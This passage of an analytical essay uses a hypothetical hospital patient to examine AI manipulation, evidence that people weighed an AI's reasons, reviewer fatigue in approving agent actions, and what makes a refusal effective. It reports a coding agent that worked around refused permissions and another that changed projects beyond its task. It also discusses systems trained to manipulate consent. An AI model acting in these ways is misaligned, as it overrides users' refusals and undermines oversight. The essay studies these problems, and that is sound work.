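| Element | Meaning | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | A system may have an incentive and not act on it, or influence people by chance without one |
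| Intent | The system behaves as if it plans for the effect | Nobody agrees on how to measure this or how much is enough |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence her | She may not know about the text, the training or the system itself, and it is unclear which of these matters |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | We need a baseline, and a view about what is good for her |

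Incentives are the easiest of the four to check in Ruth's case. Researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's choices to their effects and on to its reward. If arrows lead from the paragraph to Ruth's beliefs, then to her tick, and then to the reward, the system can increase its reward by changing what she believes. The hospital can remove that path by not training on ticks, even if it hasn't settled on a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation AI systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, although a system may also learn it by imitating human writing.

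The hospital could test for something like intent by changing what leads patients to approve. Suppose it trains a copy of the system on simulated patients who are less likely to approve when they read about stairs. If the copy stops mentioning stairs, even for patients with stairs to climb, the managers would learn that the sentence about stairs is on the tablet because of its effect on approvals. This wouldn't prove that the system plans anything.

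Some researchers avoid the problem of harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this definition would make a program manipulative if it chose the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn more, since the program has to influence pupils to be useful. They conclude that developers should take precautions without waiting for a definition. Their suggestions include making audits easier and removing incentives to build manipulative systems.

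### Asking a narrower question

If no single definition works, people can choose one that suits their purpose. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, begin their survey of the field by asking what method to use for studying manipulation, and whether the concept has to be negative or involve intention. The answers could reasonably depend on the purpose, so someone choosing a system might use a different definition from someone deciding whether to blame a manager.

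Financial regulators already judge manipulation without settling what it really is. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States, while British rules don't require intention. The danger is that the organisation under suspicion may choose the definition. If Ruth's hospital defines manipulation as making false statements, its system will pass easily, so somebody else should probably set the test.

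Legislators can also ban particular techniques. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.

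The reference to effects helps, because a regulator needn't prove that anyone set out to distort behaviour. But the article doesn't define "manipulative", and it is unclear how "purposefully" applies to a sentence that training, rather than a person, selected. The phrase about what people would otherwise have decided raises the baseline problem again. And because the ban applies only when all its conditions are met, the hospital could escape it if the operation did Ruth no significant harm, even if the system had distorted her reasons for agreeing. Obeying Article 5 therefore doesn't make a patient's consent valid.

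Under the Act's introductory text, the bans shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as getting the patient's explicit consent. That makes sense for a psychologist whose patient has agreed to an unusual therapy. But Ruth's consent is itself in doubt, so the hospital can't use it to show that the system's influence on her was acceptable.

A third option is to drop the word "manipulation" and ask whether Ruth acted for reasons that fit her own plans. Graff's account takes this approach, which often works when Ruth had plans before she saw the tablet. It is less useful when she is deciding about something she had never considered, and the definitions of manipulation were also weak in those cases.

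### What the hospital can still judge

Most concepts have unclear edges, and we can use them anyway. Some men are clearly bald, though nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. Likewise, we don't need a theory of manipulation to object when the tablet displays a false warning that Ruth will lose her place in the queue by refusing, or when managers learn that mentioning recovery lowers approvals and quietly delete any mention of it. A rule against such practices won't cover everything, but it will cover some of the worst cases.

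The hospital can also compare two systems without saying exactly where manipulation begins. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that the outcome of advice depends more on the person than the outcome of manipulation does. If a system leads everyone to pink ponies, whatever they were like before, we can predict the result without knowing who it is talking to.

To try this, the hospital could ask patients what matters most to them before they see any text, then assign them at random to one of two systems. Suppose that with the first system, 65% of those who most want to climb stairs and 55% of those who most want to avoid surgery approve the replacement. With the second, the figures are 75% and 20%. Approvals under the second system depend much more on what patients cared about beforehand, which is a reason to prefer it if the two groups are medically similar.

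The test can mislead in both directions. Good advice sometimes leads nearly everyone to the same answer, for instance when a joint is infected and has to come out. The commenter also points out that a system might pick one of two answers based on people's first remarks and then push them hard towards it. The hospital would want other measures as well, such as whether patients can describe the recovery. If those favoured the first system, the hospital would have to decide which measure mattered more. That is an ordinary decision between two products, and the hospital can make it without first defining manipulation.

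Some of Ruth's complaints don't depend on manipulation. The tablet's bare mention of injections may fall short of the standard in *McCulloch*, whether or not the paragraph about stairs was manipulative. And if she couldn't refuse without losing her care, her tick isn't voluntary, however fair the text was. A hospital should check these points first, because they are easier to establish and each may be enough to undo the consent.

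None of this would let the hospital sign the ministry's certificate. Each check can detect only one kind of fault, and a paragraph could pass all of them while changing what Ruth cares about in a way she would have refused beforehand. Results for groups don't settle individual cases either. Suppose 40% of patients approve after reading a neutral text and 60% after reading the tailored one. Then at least a third of those who approved after the tailored text would have declined after the neutral one. The hospital can't tell whether Ruth is one of them, or whether the tailored text misled them or taught them something.

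It could give the ministry a more modest document. This might state that the system wasn't trained on approvals, that staff found no false statements in a sample of its paragraphs, that each one described every reasonable option, and that refusing didn't affect anyone's place in the queue. An inspector could check each of these claims and show if it was wrong, which nobody could do with a promise that Ruth's tick was free of manipulation.

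## How can we tell whether a person understood and weighed the reasons?

An inspector could confirm everything in the hospital's document to the ministry and still not know whether Ruth Adler considered the paragraph on her tablet. She may have compared climbing stairs more easily with months of recovery, or she may have tapped the box just to reach the next screen. These cases differ in uptake, which means understanding and weighing the supplied reasons, so that a bad reason could have changed the answer. Nobody can observe uptake directly, but some kinds of evidence for it are much stronger than others.

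### Six kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence is at the top of this table and the strongest at the bottom.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can arise without uptake |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet displayed the proposal | Ruth could have read it | She was looking at something else |
| She opened it | She reached the text | She scrolled down because the button was at the bottom |
| She understood it, by her own account or in a quiz | She thinks she follows it, or can pick out correct answers | She overrates herself, guesses, or finds the answers on the page |
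| She restated it | She can produce the content herself | She repeats the system's phrases, or software writes the answer |
| She questioned it | Something in it made her want to know more | She asks a stock question to be polite |
| She would have refused it if the reasons had been bad | The reasons affected her answer | She refuses everything, or knows she is taking a test |

The order is only rough. Ruth might ask a sharp question about the anaesthetic without being able to describe the operation.

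Patients' own reports are a poor guide to what they understand. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found a gap between how well people thought they understood and their measured understanding. People commonly misunderstood the consequences of refusing, among other things. This matters for Ruth because a patient who thinks refusal is worse than it is will accept a worse offer, as in the setter model.

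Understanding is harder to fake when a person has to restate the reasons. In teach-back, a professional explains something, the patient explains it back or demonstrates it, and the professional clears up any misunderstanding and checks again (*Teach-back*, a systematic review). *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review of surgical consent, reports that interactive methods appear to work better than others, particularly when they include feedback or teach-back. But in a 2021 survey that the review cites, only 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

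A patient's questions are good evidence of what they understood, but a lack of questions proves little. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood, mostly by asking whether they had any questions. Someone who has missed a key point may not know what to ask. In another study cited in the evaluation, 40% of clinical research participants had not felt able to ask questions. Staff may also overestimate how often they check understanding, since an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that in nearly 83% of them, nobody did.

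A persuasive paragraph may also make people less likely to ask questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask a language model follow-up questions. If Ruth asks nothing, she may have understood everything, or she may have thought the paragraph looked too complete to question.

Only evidence about whether Ruth would have refused a worse paragraph bears directly on whether she weighed the reasons. That evidence is also the hardest to get, because she saw only one paragraph.

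### Why approval rates settle little

The right approval rate depends on how many proposals deserve approval, so a hospital can't tell from refusal rates alone whether patients or surgeons understood and weighed the reasons. People who approve nearly everything may not be paying attention, or nearly every proposal may deserve approval.

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 970 are harmless and 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves only the harmless ones, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only 0.9 of the dangerous requests.

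Claude Code is a tool that writes and runs software, and it can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people click by reflex. They may well do so, but we can't infer this from the rate without knowing what they were approving.

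Changes in the approval rate are only slightly more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

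Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. But better code could produce the same pattern, since a careful reviewer would approve more of it and find less to comment on. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and don't rule it out. They also found that the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and they suspect that the code spent most of that time in a queue. If so, a hospital can't assume that a long gap before someone ticks a box means they read carefully.

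Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. This approval fatigue also causes problems for systems that learn from past approvals. Yan suggested that an agent could propose standing rules based on what a user had approved before. If fatigue had led the user to approve actions without careful review, the agent would base its proposed rules on those approvals.

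### Planting a known error

We learn more from a person's refusals when we already know which proposals they should refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends seeding an agent's output with known errors to check whether the user catches them. This could also help with the puzzle about code review. If people caught equally obvious seeded errors less often as they gained experience, better code couldn't explain the decline.

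Anthropic's announcement describes a large test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

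Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in low scores for human reviewers, since it published the figures to justify replacing individual approvals with its own automated check. The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects or risking their own files, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether all 143 had noticed the danger or some of them just refused commands now and then.

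Even if people at work actually caught dangerous commands three times as often, most would still get through. The fall over a session is also consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness.

In ordinary use of the product, people reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Perhaps they think harder about a plan because they can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a single command means little on its own. But plans may be wrong more often, and rejecting one may be a normal way to ask for changes. Without knowing which plans were bad, we can't conclude that people judge plans better.

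The contrast still suggests that Ruth's hospital could try putting the decision about her knee first, on its own, and presenting it as a plan for the next six months. If she has to approve a privacy notice, a data-sharing form and thirty questionnaire answers on her tablet before she reaches the operation, she may approve the knee replacement with as little thought.

### Asking people for their reasons

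A more direct remedy is to make people explain their answers. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with students in an American data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal, and a language model returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source.

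The main comparison involved 129 students. Half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while the others also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 81% | 65% | 0.5 |
| Click and written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |

The last column is a calculation from the group averages, not a result that Tao and colleagues report. The discrimination index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, separately from how readily they say yes. Suppose each suggestion gives a student an impression of its quality, and she accepts it if the impression is good enough. Sound suggestions make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

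$$d' = z(\text{share of sound accepted}) - z(\text{share of flawed accepted})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the students who only clicked, this gives 0.88 − 0.39, or about 0.5. For those who wrote reasons, it gives 1.08 − (−0.23), or about 1.3.

If a student had to pick the better of one sound and one flawed suggestion, a d′ of 0.5 would mean that she was right about 64% of the time, and a d′ of 1.3 about 82%. At zero, she might as well toss a coin. If the written reasons had only made students more suspicious, they would have accepted fewer suggestions of both kinds, and d′ need not have changed. (Group averages give only a rough value. If the students in a group differ a lot in how readily they accept things, the averages will usually make them look worse at telling suggestions apart than they are.)

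Requiring separate clicks didn't seem to help much. Among students who only clicked, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, about the same as the 32% in another group who chose a single "accept all" option. Among students who also wrote reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

But many of the reasons were thin. Students often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with something like "worth adding", or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. When students rejected the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another common objection was that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 students gave no other reason. These students were right to reject the theory, but they might have accepted an equally fictitious one that supported their argument.

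So a patient's written reason may improve her decision and still be poor evidence of how she made it. Tao and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of the extra time and the hint that some suggestions deserve doubt, so the benefit may also come from either of those. The students in the study were deciding about ungraded coursework, and half of the suggestions were bad, a much higher rate than people would normally face.

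Ruth's hospital could reasonably ask her to write one sentence about why she chose the operation and one about what worries her. It would have to keep autocomplete off while she writes. It shouldn't grade her prose or treat a fluent answer as proof that she weighed the reasons.

### When explanations make people agree

In several recent experiments, explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at spotting bad advice. So even if a hospital's explanations are good, people may not understand and weigh the reasons they are given.

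In a preregistered experiment, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases when it came with an explanation and 69.9% when it didn't. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. By the same rough calculation as before, d′ was about 0.3 either way. People made more correct decisions with explanations only because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right.

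Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants overrode wrong advice in 25.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the overall advice. But the agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the system to be equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model. Ruth might be similarly impressed to read that her scan and her questionnaire "both support" a replacement, even if one program had interpreted both.

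Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Participants saw a language model's prediction, sometimes with an explanation. They followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

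Experts can also be misled by AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When they judged that a source the model cited supported its answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no such support. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they saw support, compared with 92% when they didn't. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so an answer they already found convincing may have made its sources look better. Overall, the model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so a rule against relying on it would have led to worse answers.

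Asking Dr Lund whether he trusts the system wouldn't tell us much about whether he understood and weighed its reasons either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study of mostly nurses, clinicians reported less trust in incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them.

Explanations can help people catch errors too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They agreed with a language model's correct answers 89.2% of the time when they saw its explanations, compared with 62.5% when they saw only its answers. They recovered from its wrong answers 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without.

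The difference may lie in what people can check. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to find a flaw in an argument, whereas someone judging a used car can read that its mileage is low for its age and still not know what it is worth. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest that describing how a system reached its advice adds no evidence about the car itself.

Ruth can check some of the claims in her paragraph, such as whether she lives on the third floor and whether the lift works. To check how many patients climb stairs without pain after a year, she needs the hospital to give her the results. A longer explanation without those results would mostly give her more claims to take on trust.

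### Showing what an approval will do

The hospital could instead tell people what will happen if they say yes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried this with requests from AI agents. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices that the user did not want to share.

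Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens to decide on six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| Approval screen | Approved unsafe requests | Approved harmless requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| The same, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 |
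| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 |

The d′ values are again calculated from the group averages. They suggest that people were telling the requests apart better, rather than just refusing more of them.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around their consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people used each screen, and the analysis was exploratory. The consequence screen also didn't help with violations that depended on several steps in sequence. For these, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen.

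A version for Ruth might read, "You told us you have promised to look after your grandson this summer. Recovery from this operation would probably last until September." Both facts could already be in her file, pages apart. Putting them together means she doesn't have to spot the conflict herself, but she still decides which matters more.

But she would then depend on whoever wrote that sentence. A system that aimed to get her tick could mention the stairs there instead. Hossain and colleagues recognise the general danger and suggest a further study that gives people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether they notice.

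### Helping to build the system

Perhaps Ruth would judge the reasons better if she had helped shape the system that writes them. The hospital could let her correct the system's profile of her, try out its advice and then correct the profile again. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) explored whether this kind of participation might lead people to trust a system too much.

In a study by Fell, twelve people in the UK each helped design an agent to represent their preferences about home energy use. A language model first wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview, participants corrected the description, answered questions about a few imaginary situations and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the agent again. Participants and agents later answered a new set of questions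 separately.

Ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new questions, though, the match between a person's answers and their agent's ranged from almost complete to very poor. The agents' answers varied less than the people's, and the agents never chose "neither". Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, the agent was the one in favour.

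Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". By the end of the interviews, most people had seen their agent give answers they liked, partly because they had corrected the ones they didn't. They could not see that all the agents leaned in the same direction. Some participants also preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, so part of the agreement came from people adopting the agents' answers.

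The study doesn't show that taking part caused the overtrust, because it had no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to design it. Its sample of twelve people was also very small. As Fell points out, the later answers aren't a fixed standard either, because people's views on unfamiliar subjects can change from one week to the next.

Still, Ruth's hospital shouldn't treat "I helped to write my profile" as evidence that the system's reasons are hers. It would learn more by asking the system and Ruth separately about a choice they had never discussed, such as whether she would accept a longer wait for a smaller operation. If the answers differed, the hospital could find out why before the system wrote anything about her knee.

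### A test for Ruth

These findings suggest a short test that a nurse could run before Ruth makes her decision.

1. Teach-back. The nurse puts the tablet away and asks Ruth what the surgeon will do, what the next few months will be like, what else she could choose, and what will happen if she refuses. If Ruth says that she will be looking after her grandson in a fortnight, the nurse explains the recovery again and asks her to describe it once more.
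2. One altered reason. Ruth has said that the stairs matter most to her, and that she is nine out of ten sure about the operation. The nurse asks her to imagine that her building has a reliable lift, and then asks how sure she is now.
3. One omitted drawback. The nurse hands her two practice paragraphs about the replacement and says that at least one is complete. One of them leaves out the recovery. The nurse asks whether a friend in Ruth's position would need to know anything that isn't there.

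If Ruth's rating drops from nine to six when she imagines the lift, the stairs were probably affecting her decision. If it stays at nine, the result is harder to interpret. She may have another good reason, such as her walking holiday, just as a model may keep its answer when researchers delete one of several clues. The nurse should ask what makes her sure now. If Ruth says she trusts Dr Lund, that is a good answer, but it means the paragraph about stairs had little effect on her decision.

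The test also needs a way to identify people who object to everything. The complete paragraph does this in the third part. In the second part, the nurse could also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the hospital building. If Ruth becomes just as unsure, she is probably reacting to the questioning and not to the reasons.

A poor result on a test of understanding shouldn't alone prevent Ruth from having her operation. Philosophers disagree about how much a patient must understand for her consent to be valid, and she is entitled to choose for reasons that nobody else finds convincing. If she does badly, someone should discuss the decision with her again in a better way, perhaps with her daughter there.

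### Is it acceptable to plant errors?

The nurse tells Ruth that she is taking a test and that parts of it aren't true. This weakens the test, because Ruth will look for faults that she might have missed when she was alone with the tablet. Her result shows whether she can find faults when asked to, but not whether she would have found them unprompted.

A secret test would measure Ruth's ordinary attention better, but the hospital would have to lie to her about her own operation while she was deciding whether to have it. The false sentence might also continue to influence her after the nurse corrected it, since secretly swapping people's choices in the choice-blindness experiments affected their later preferences. The hospital could instead run secret tests on volunteers who imagine they are deciding about a knee operation, and use the results to improve the text for everyone.

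Secret tests are easier to justify for Dr Lund. His signature is supposed to protect patients, and he can agree beforehand that the hospital will sometimes send him a flawed plan without telling him which one. He also signs often enough for the results to show how careful he is. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of planted errors and a careless one catches 20%, and we start by assuming Dr Lund is equally likely to be either. If he catches one error, the chance that he is careful rises to 80%. If he catches three in a row, it rises to about 98%. Ruth will probably make her decision only once, so nobody can test her this way.

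The hospital would have to stop every planted error before it reached a patient, even if Dr Lund approved it, much as Anthropic's researchers changed only the text that testers saw. Staff would also need a quick way to check whether a suspicious plan is real, or they might start to dismiss actual mistakes as tests. Managers should also look at how often Dr Lund rejects sound plans, since a surgeon who fears punishment for missing an error can protect himself by rejecting everything. If he misses most of the errors that come after his fortieth signature of the afternoon, the hospital may need to give him fewer plans to sign.

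### What passing leaves open

Suppose Ruth passes every part. She describes the recovery, becomes less sure when she imagines the lift, and notices that one paragraph leaves out the bad months. This is good evidence that she understood what she read and gave it some weight, but the system may still have manipulated her.

The perfectly rational patients from earlier would pass this test too, because they understood the recommendation and would have refused without it. Yet the hospital steered them by choosing which facts they learned. The test would also miss the influence of a true story that had changed how much Ruth minds an unnecessary operation, because she would explain her new priorities clearly and her confidence would change with them.

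The hospital could also spoil the test by training the system on the results. If developers rewarded the system whenever patients passed, it might learn to explain the drawbacks that nurses asked about and neglect the rest. Changing the questions often and having someone outside the hospital write them would both help.

An outsider might also ask about treatments that the tablet never showed. The nurse's test of whether Ruth notices a missing drawback works only because somebody has already told Ruth about that drawback. Nobody has told her about supervised exercise, so she can't notice that it is missing, however carefully she reads.

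## What makes an opportunity to object real?

Ruth Adler never complained that supervised exercise was missing from the options on her tablet. Suppose the hospital had put a "Raise a concern" button at the bottom of the screen, and 97% of patients never pressed it. The managers might conclude that nearly everyone is happy with the options the system picks.

Whether they are right depends on how hard it is to get as far as pressing the button. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients would object if they knew what the system had left out and could easily say so. If only one in ten of those 30 gets that far, 3 press the button, and 27 of the 97 silent patients (28%) have an unheard objection. The managers have learned almost nothing from the silence, since the share was 30% to begin with. If nine in ten got that far, 27 would press the button, and only 3 of the 73 silent patients (4%) would have an unheard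 objection.

### When silence counts as consent

Political philosophers have argued about silence for centuries, because hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey a government. John Locke thought that people consent tacitly by living in a country, or even by travelling on its roads. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), accepts that silence can be genuine consent but thinks this is much rarer than Locke supposed. In his example, a chairman tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and the members have consented. Simmons gives five conditions for this:

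1. The person is aware of what is happening and knows that her consent is in question.
2. There is a definite period, of reasonable length, in which she may dissent, and she knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The means of dissenting are reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Dissenting won't have extremely bad consequences for her.

In one of Simmons's variations, the chairman asks anyone who objects to cut off an arm. The board's silence would then show only that its members wanted to avoid the injury. David Hume made a similar point in 1748. He compared a poor man who stays in his country, because he has no money and speaks no other language, to someone carried aboard a ship asleep. The passenger's staying on board doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

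Ruth's silence about exercise isn't consent, because she didn't know there was anything to consent to. The hospital could tell her why it left exercise out and add, "If you would like to wait for it, tell us by Friday." If she read this and did nothing, her silence would be some evidence that she didn't want to wait.

Even a real opportunity to object wouldn't be enough for an operation, where a hospital should ask for an actual yes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is just as strict about consent to the use of personal information. Its introductory text rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

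### Decisions that people can contest

A hospital can't ask Ruth to agree to each of ten omissions without giving her the long list it was trying to spare her. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests another standard for decisions like these. Pettit defines domination as living under someone else's power to interfere arbitrarily. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can always contest it effectively, whether or not they agreed to it beforehand.

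On his account, effective contestation has three requirements. Decision-makers must act on reasons that others can examine, so that there is something to challenge. People need a channel for their challenges. They also need a forum that gives each challenge a proper hearing, though not every challenge has to succeed.

Pettit's standard suits the selection stage better than it suits the operation. The hospital may reasonably drop exercise as an option before hearing Ruth's complaint, as long as it hears her before surgery. But it must not wait until it has replaced her knee to invite her to contest the decision.

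A right to object may favour people who are good at objecting. A retired solicitor will find the form and quote the policy, while someone in pain who speaks little English will probably accept what the tablet offers. The hospital can reduce this inequality by letting relatives, nurses and patients' organisations object on a patient's behalf. It can also correct the filter for everybody when one patient finds a fault in it, so others don't each have to complain.

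### Six parts of a real opportunity

Together these ideas give a test of whether an opportunity to object is real. Simmons's conditions require that the person have the knowledge and time to object and be able to bear the consequences. Pettit's requirements add that someone must be able to assess the reasons and that a good challenge must be able to change the result. The setter model adds the need for a tolerable alternative, because a patient whose fallback is intolerable will accept almost anything.

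In the table, suppose that "Raise a concern" sends a message to an office with no power over the system.

| Part | What it requires | Ruth at her tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows that someone narrowed her options, on what grounds, and how to object | She has never heard of the ten discarded plans |
| Time | She can think, and object before the decision takes effect | The screen asks for a tick now and mentions no later chance |
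| Competence | She, or someone helping her, can understand the reasons well enough to find fault with them | She can judge what recovery would mean for her, but not how the system ranked the plans |
| Cost | Objecting doesn't lose her anything important | She thinks she might lose her place in the queue |
| Alternative | Something tolerable happens if she refuses | She could have injections, but the tablet gives only a name and a date |
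| Effect | A good objection can change the outcome | The office sends a polite reply and the options stay the same |

If one part fails completely, strength in the others can't make up for it. A month to think won't help Ruth if she doesn't know that anything is missing, and neither will a full explanation if nobody can act on her reply.

Ruth will decide whether to object based on what she expects to lose by objecting, so the managers have to protect her place in the queue and tell her it is protected before she decides.

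The test applies to Dr Lund as well. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The advice is that human reviewers need the authority to override a system and confidence that they won't be penalised for doing so. A penalty can be small. If Dr Lund can approve a plan with one tap but must write half a page to reject it, he has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the patient.

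### Refusals that don't stick

An interface can offer a person the chance to refuse even when refusing has no effect. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026, one of the 18 practitioners described using Codex, a coding agent, to find a software fault. The agent was in a mode in which it was supposed to ask for permission. The practitioner refused several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the practitioner said.

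This is one person's recollection. The researchers also point out that an agent may continue after a refusal without bypassing it. For example, someone who won't let an agent read customers' records may be glad if it finishes the job with made-up records. The practitioner complained that they couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set.

The difficulty is partly that "no" can mean more than one thing. In the researchers' example, a user who denies an agent access to a passwords file may object only to the agent reading that file, or may want it to avoid anything that needs the password. Permission systems usually record both as the same refusal. The researchers recommend letting people say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach.

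Other interviewees never got the chance to refuse. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions, so no approval request appeared. In a survey after the interviews, 57.9% of the 107 people who answered the permissions questions wanted lasting records of what agents had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents could do. Such records would at least have let the first practitioner check what happened after the refusals.

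Ruth's hospital could get round a refusal simply by asking again. Suppose she declines the replacement, and the next morning her tablet offers it with a new paragraph about her daughter. The day after that, it tries her walking holiday. If each version has a 20% chance of persuading a patient like her, then after five versions the share who have agreed is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

A system that can keep asking indefinitely has an advantage over a patient, because a single yes overrides every earlier refusal. Each new request could make the patient more or less likely to agree, since some people wear down and others get annoyed. If the file contains only the last answer, it will include the yes but none of the earlier refusals.

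So Ruth's refusal should stand until something relevant changes, such as a new scan or a newly available treatment. The hospital should also ask whether she is refusing this operation, any surgery, or a decision this week. Suggesting a partial replacement would be helpful if she is refusing only this operation, but it would ignore her answer if she has ruled out surgery.

An opportunity to object is real if a good enough objection would change something. An objection doesn't have to succeed. If Ruth asks for exercise this month and the hospital has no physiotherapist, a manager can listen carefully and still say no. But if her refusal could never change anything, the hospital has a record of her disagreement and nobody has considered whether she was right.

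The hospital could check this by reversing the seeded-error test. Staff would submit 20 objections for fictitious patients, ten sound and ten groundless, to the complaints office. If the office changes the plan for nine of the sound cases and one of the groundless ones, patients have a real way to object. If it changes none, they don't, even if it replies kindly to each objection. If it changes all 20, it is accepting objections whether or not they are sound.

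### Who supplies the objections?

Even with all six parts in place, Ruth might not think of anything to object to. The system could also write the case against the operation, but that may not help. For example, it could print "Some patients are unhappy with the scar" under the paragraph about stairs. This is true and sounds balanced, but Ruth doesn't mind about the scar, so she ticks the box feeling that she has considered both sides.

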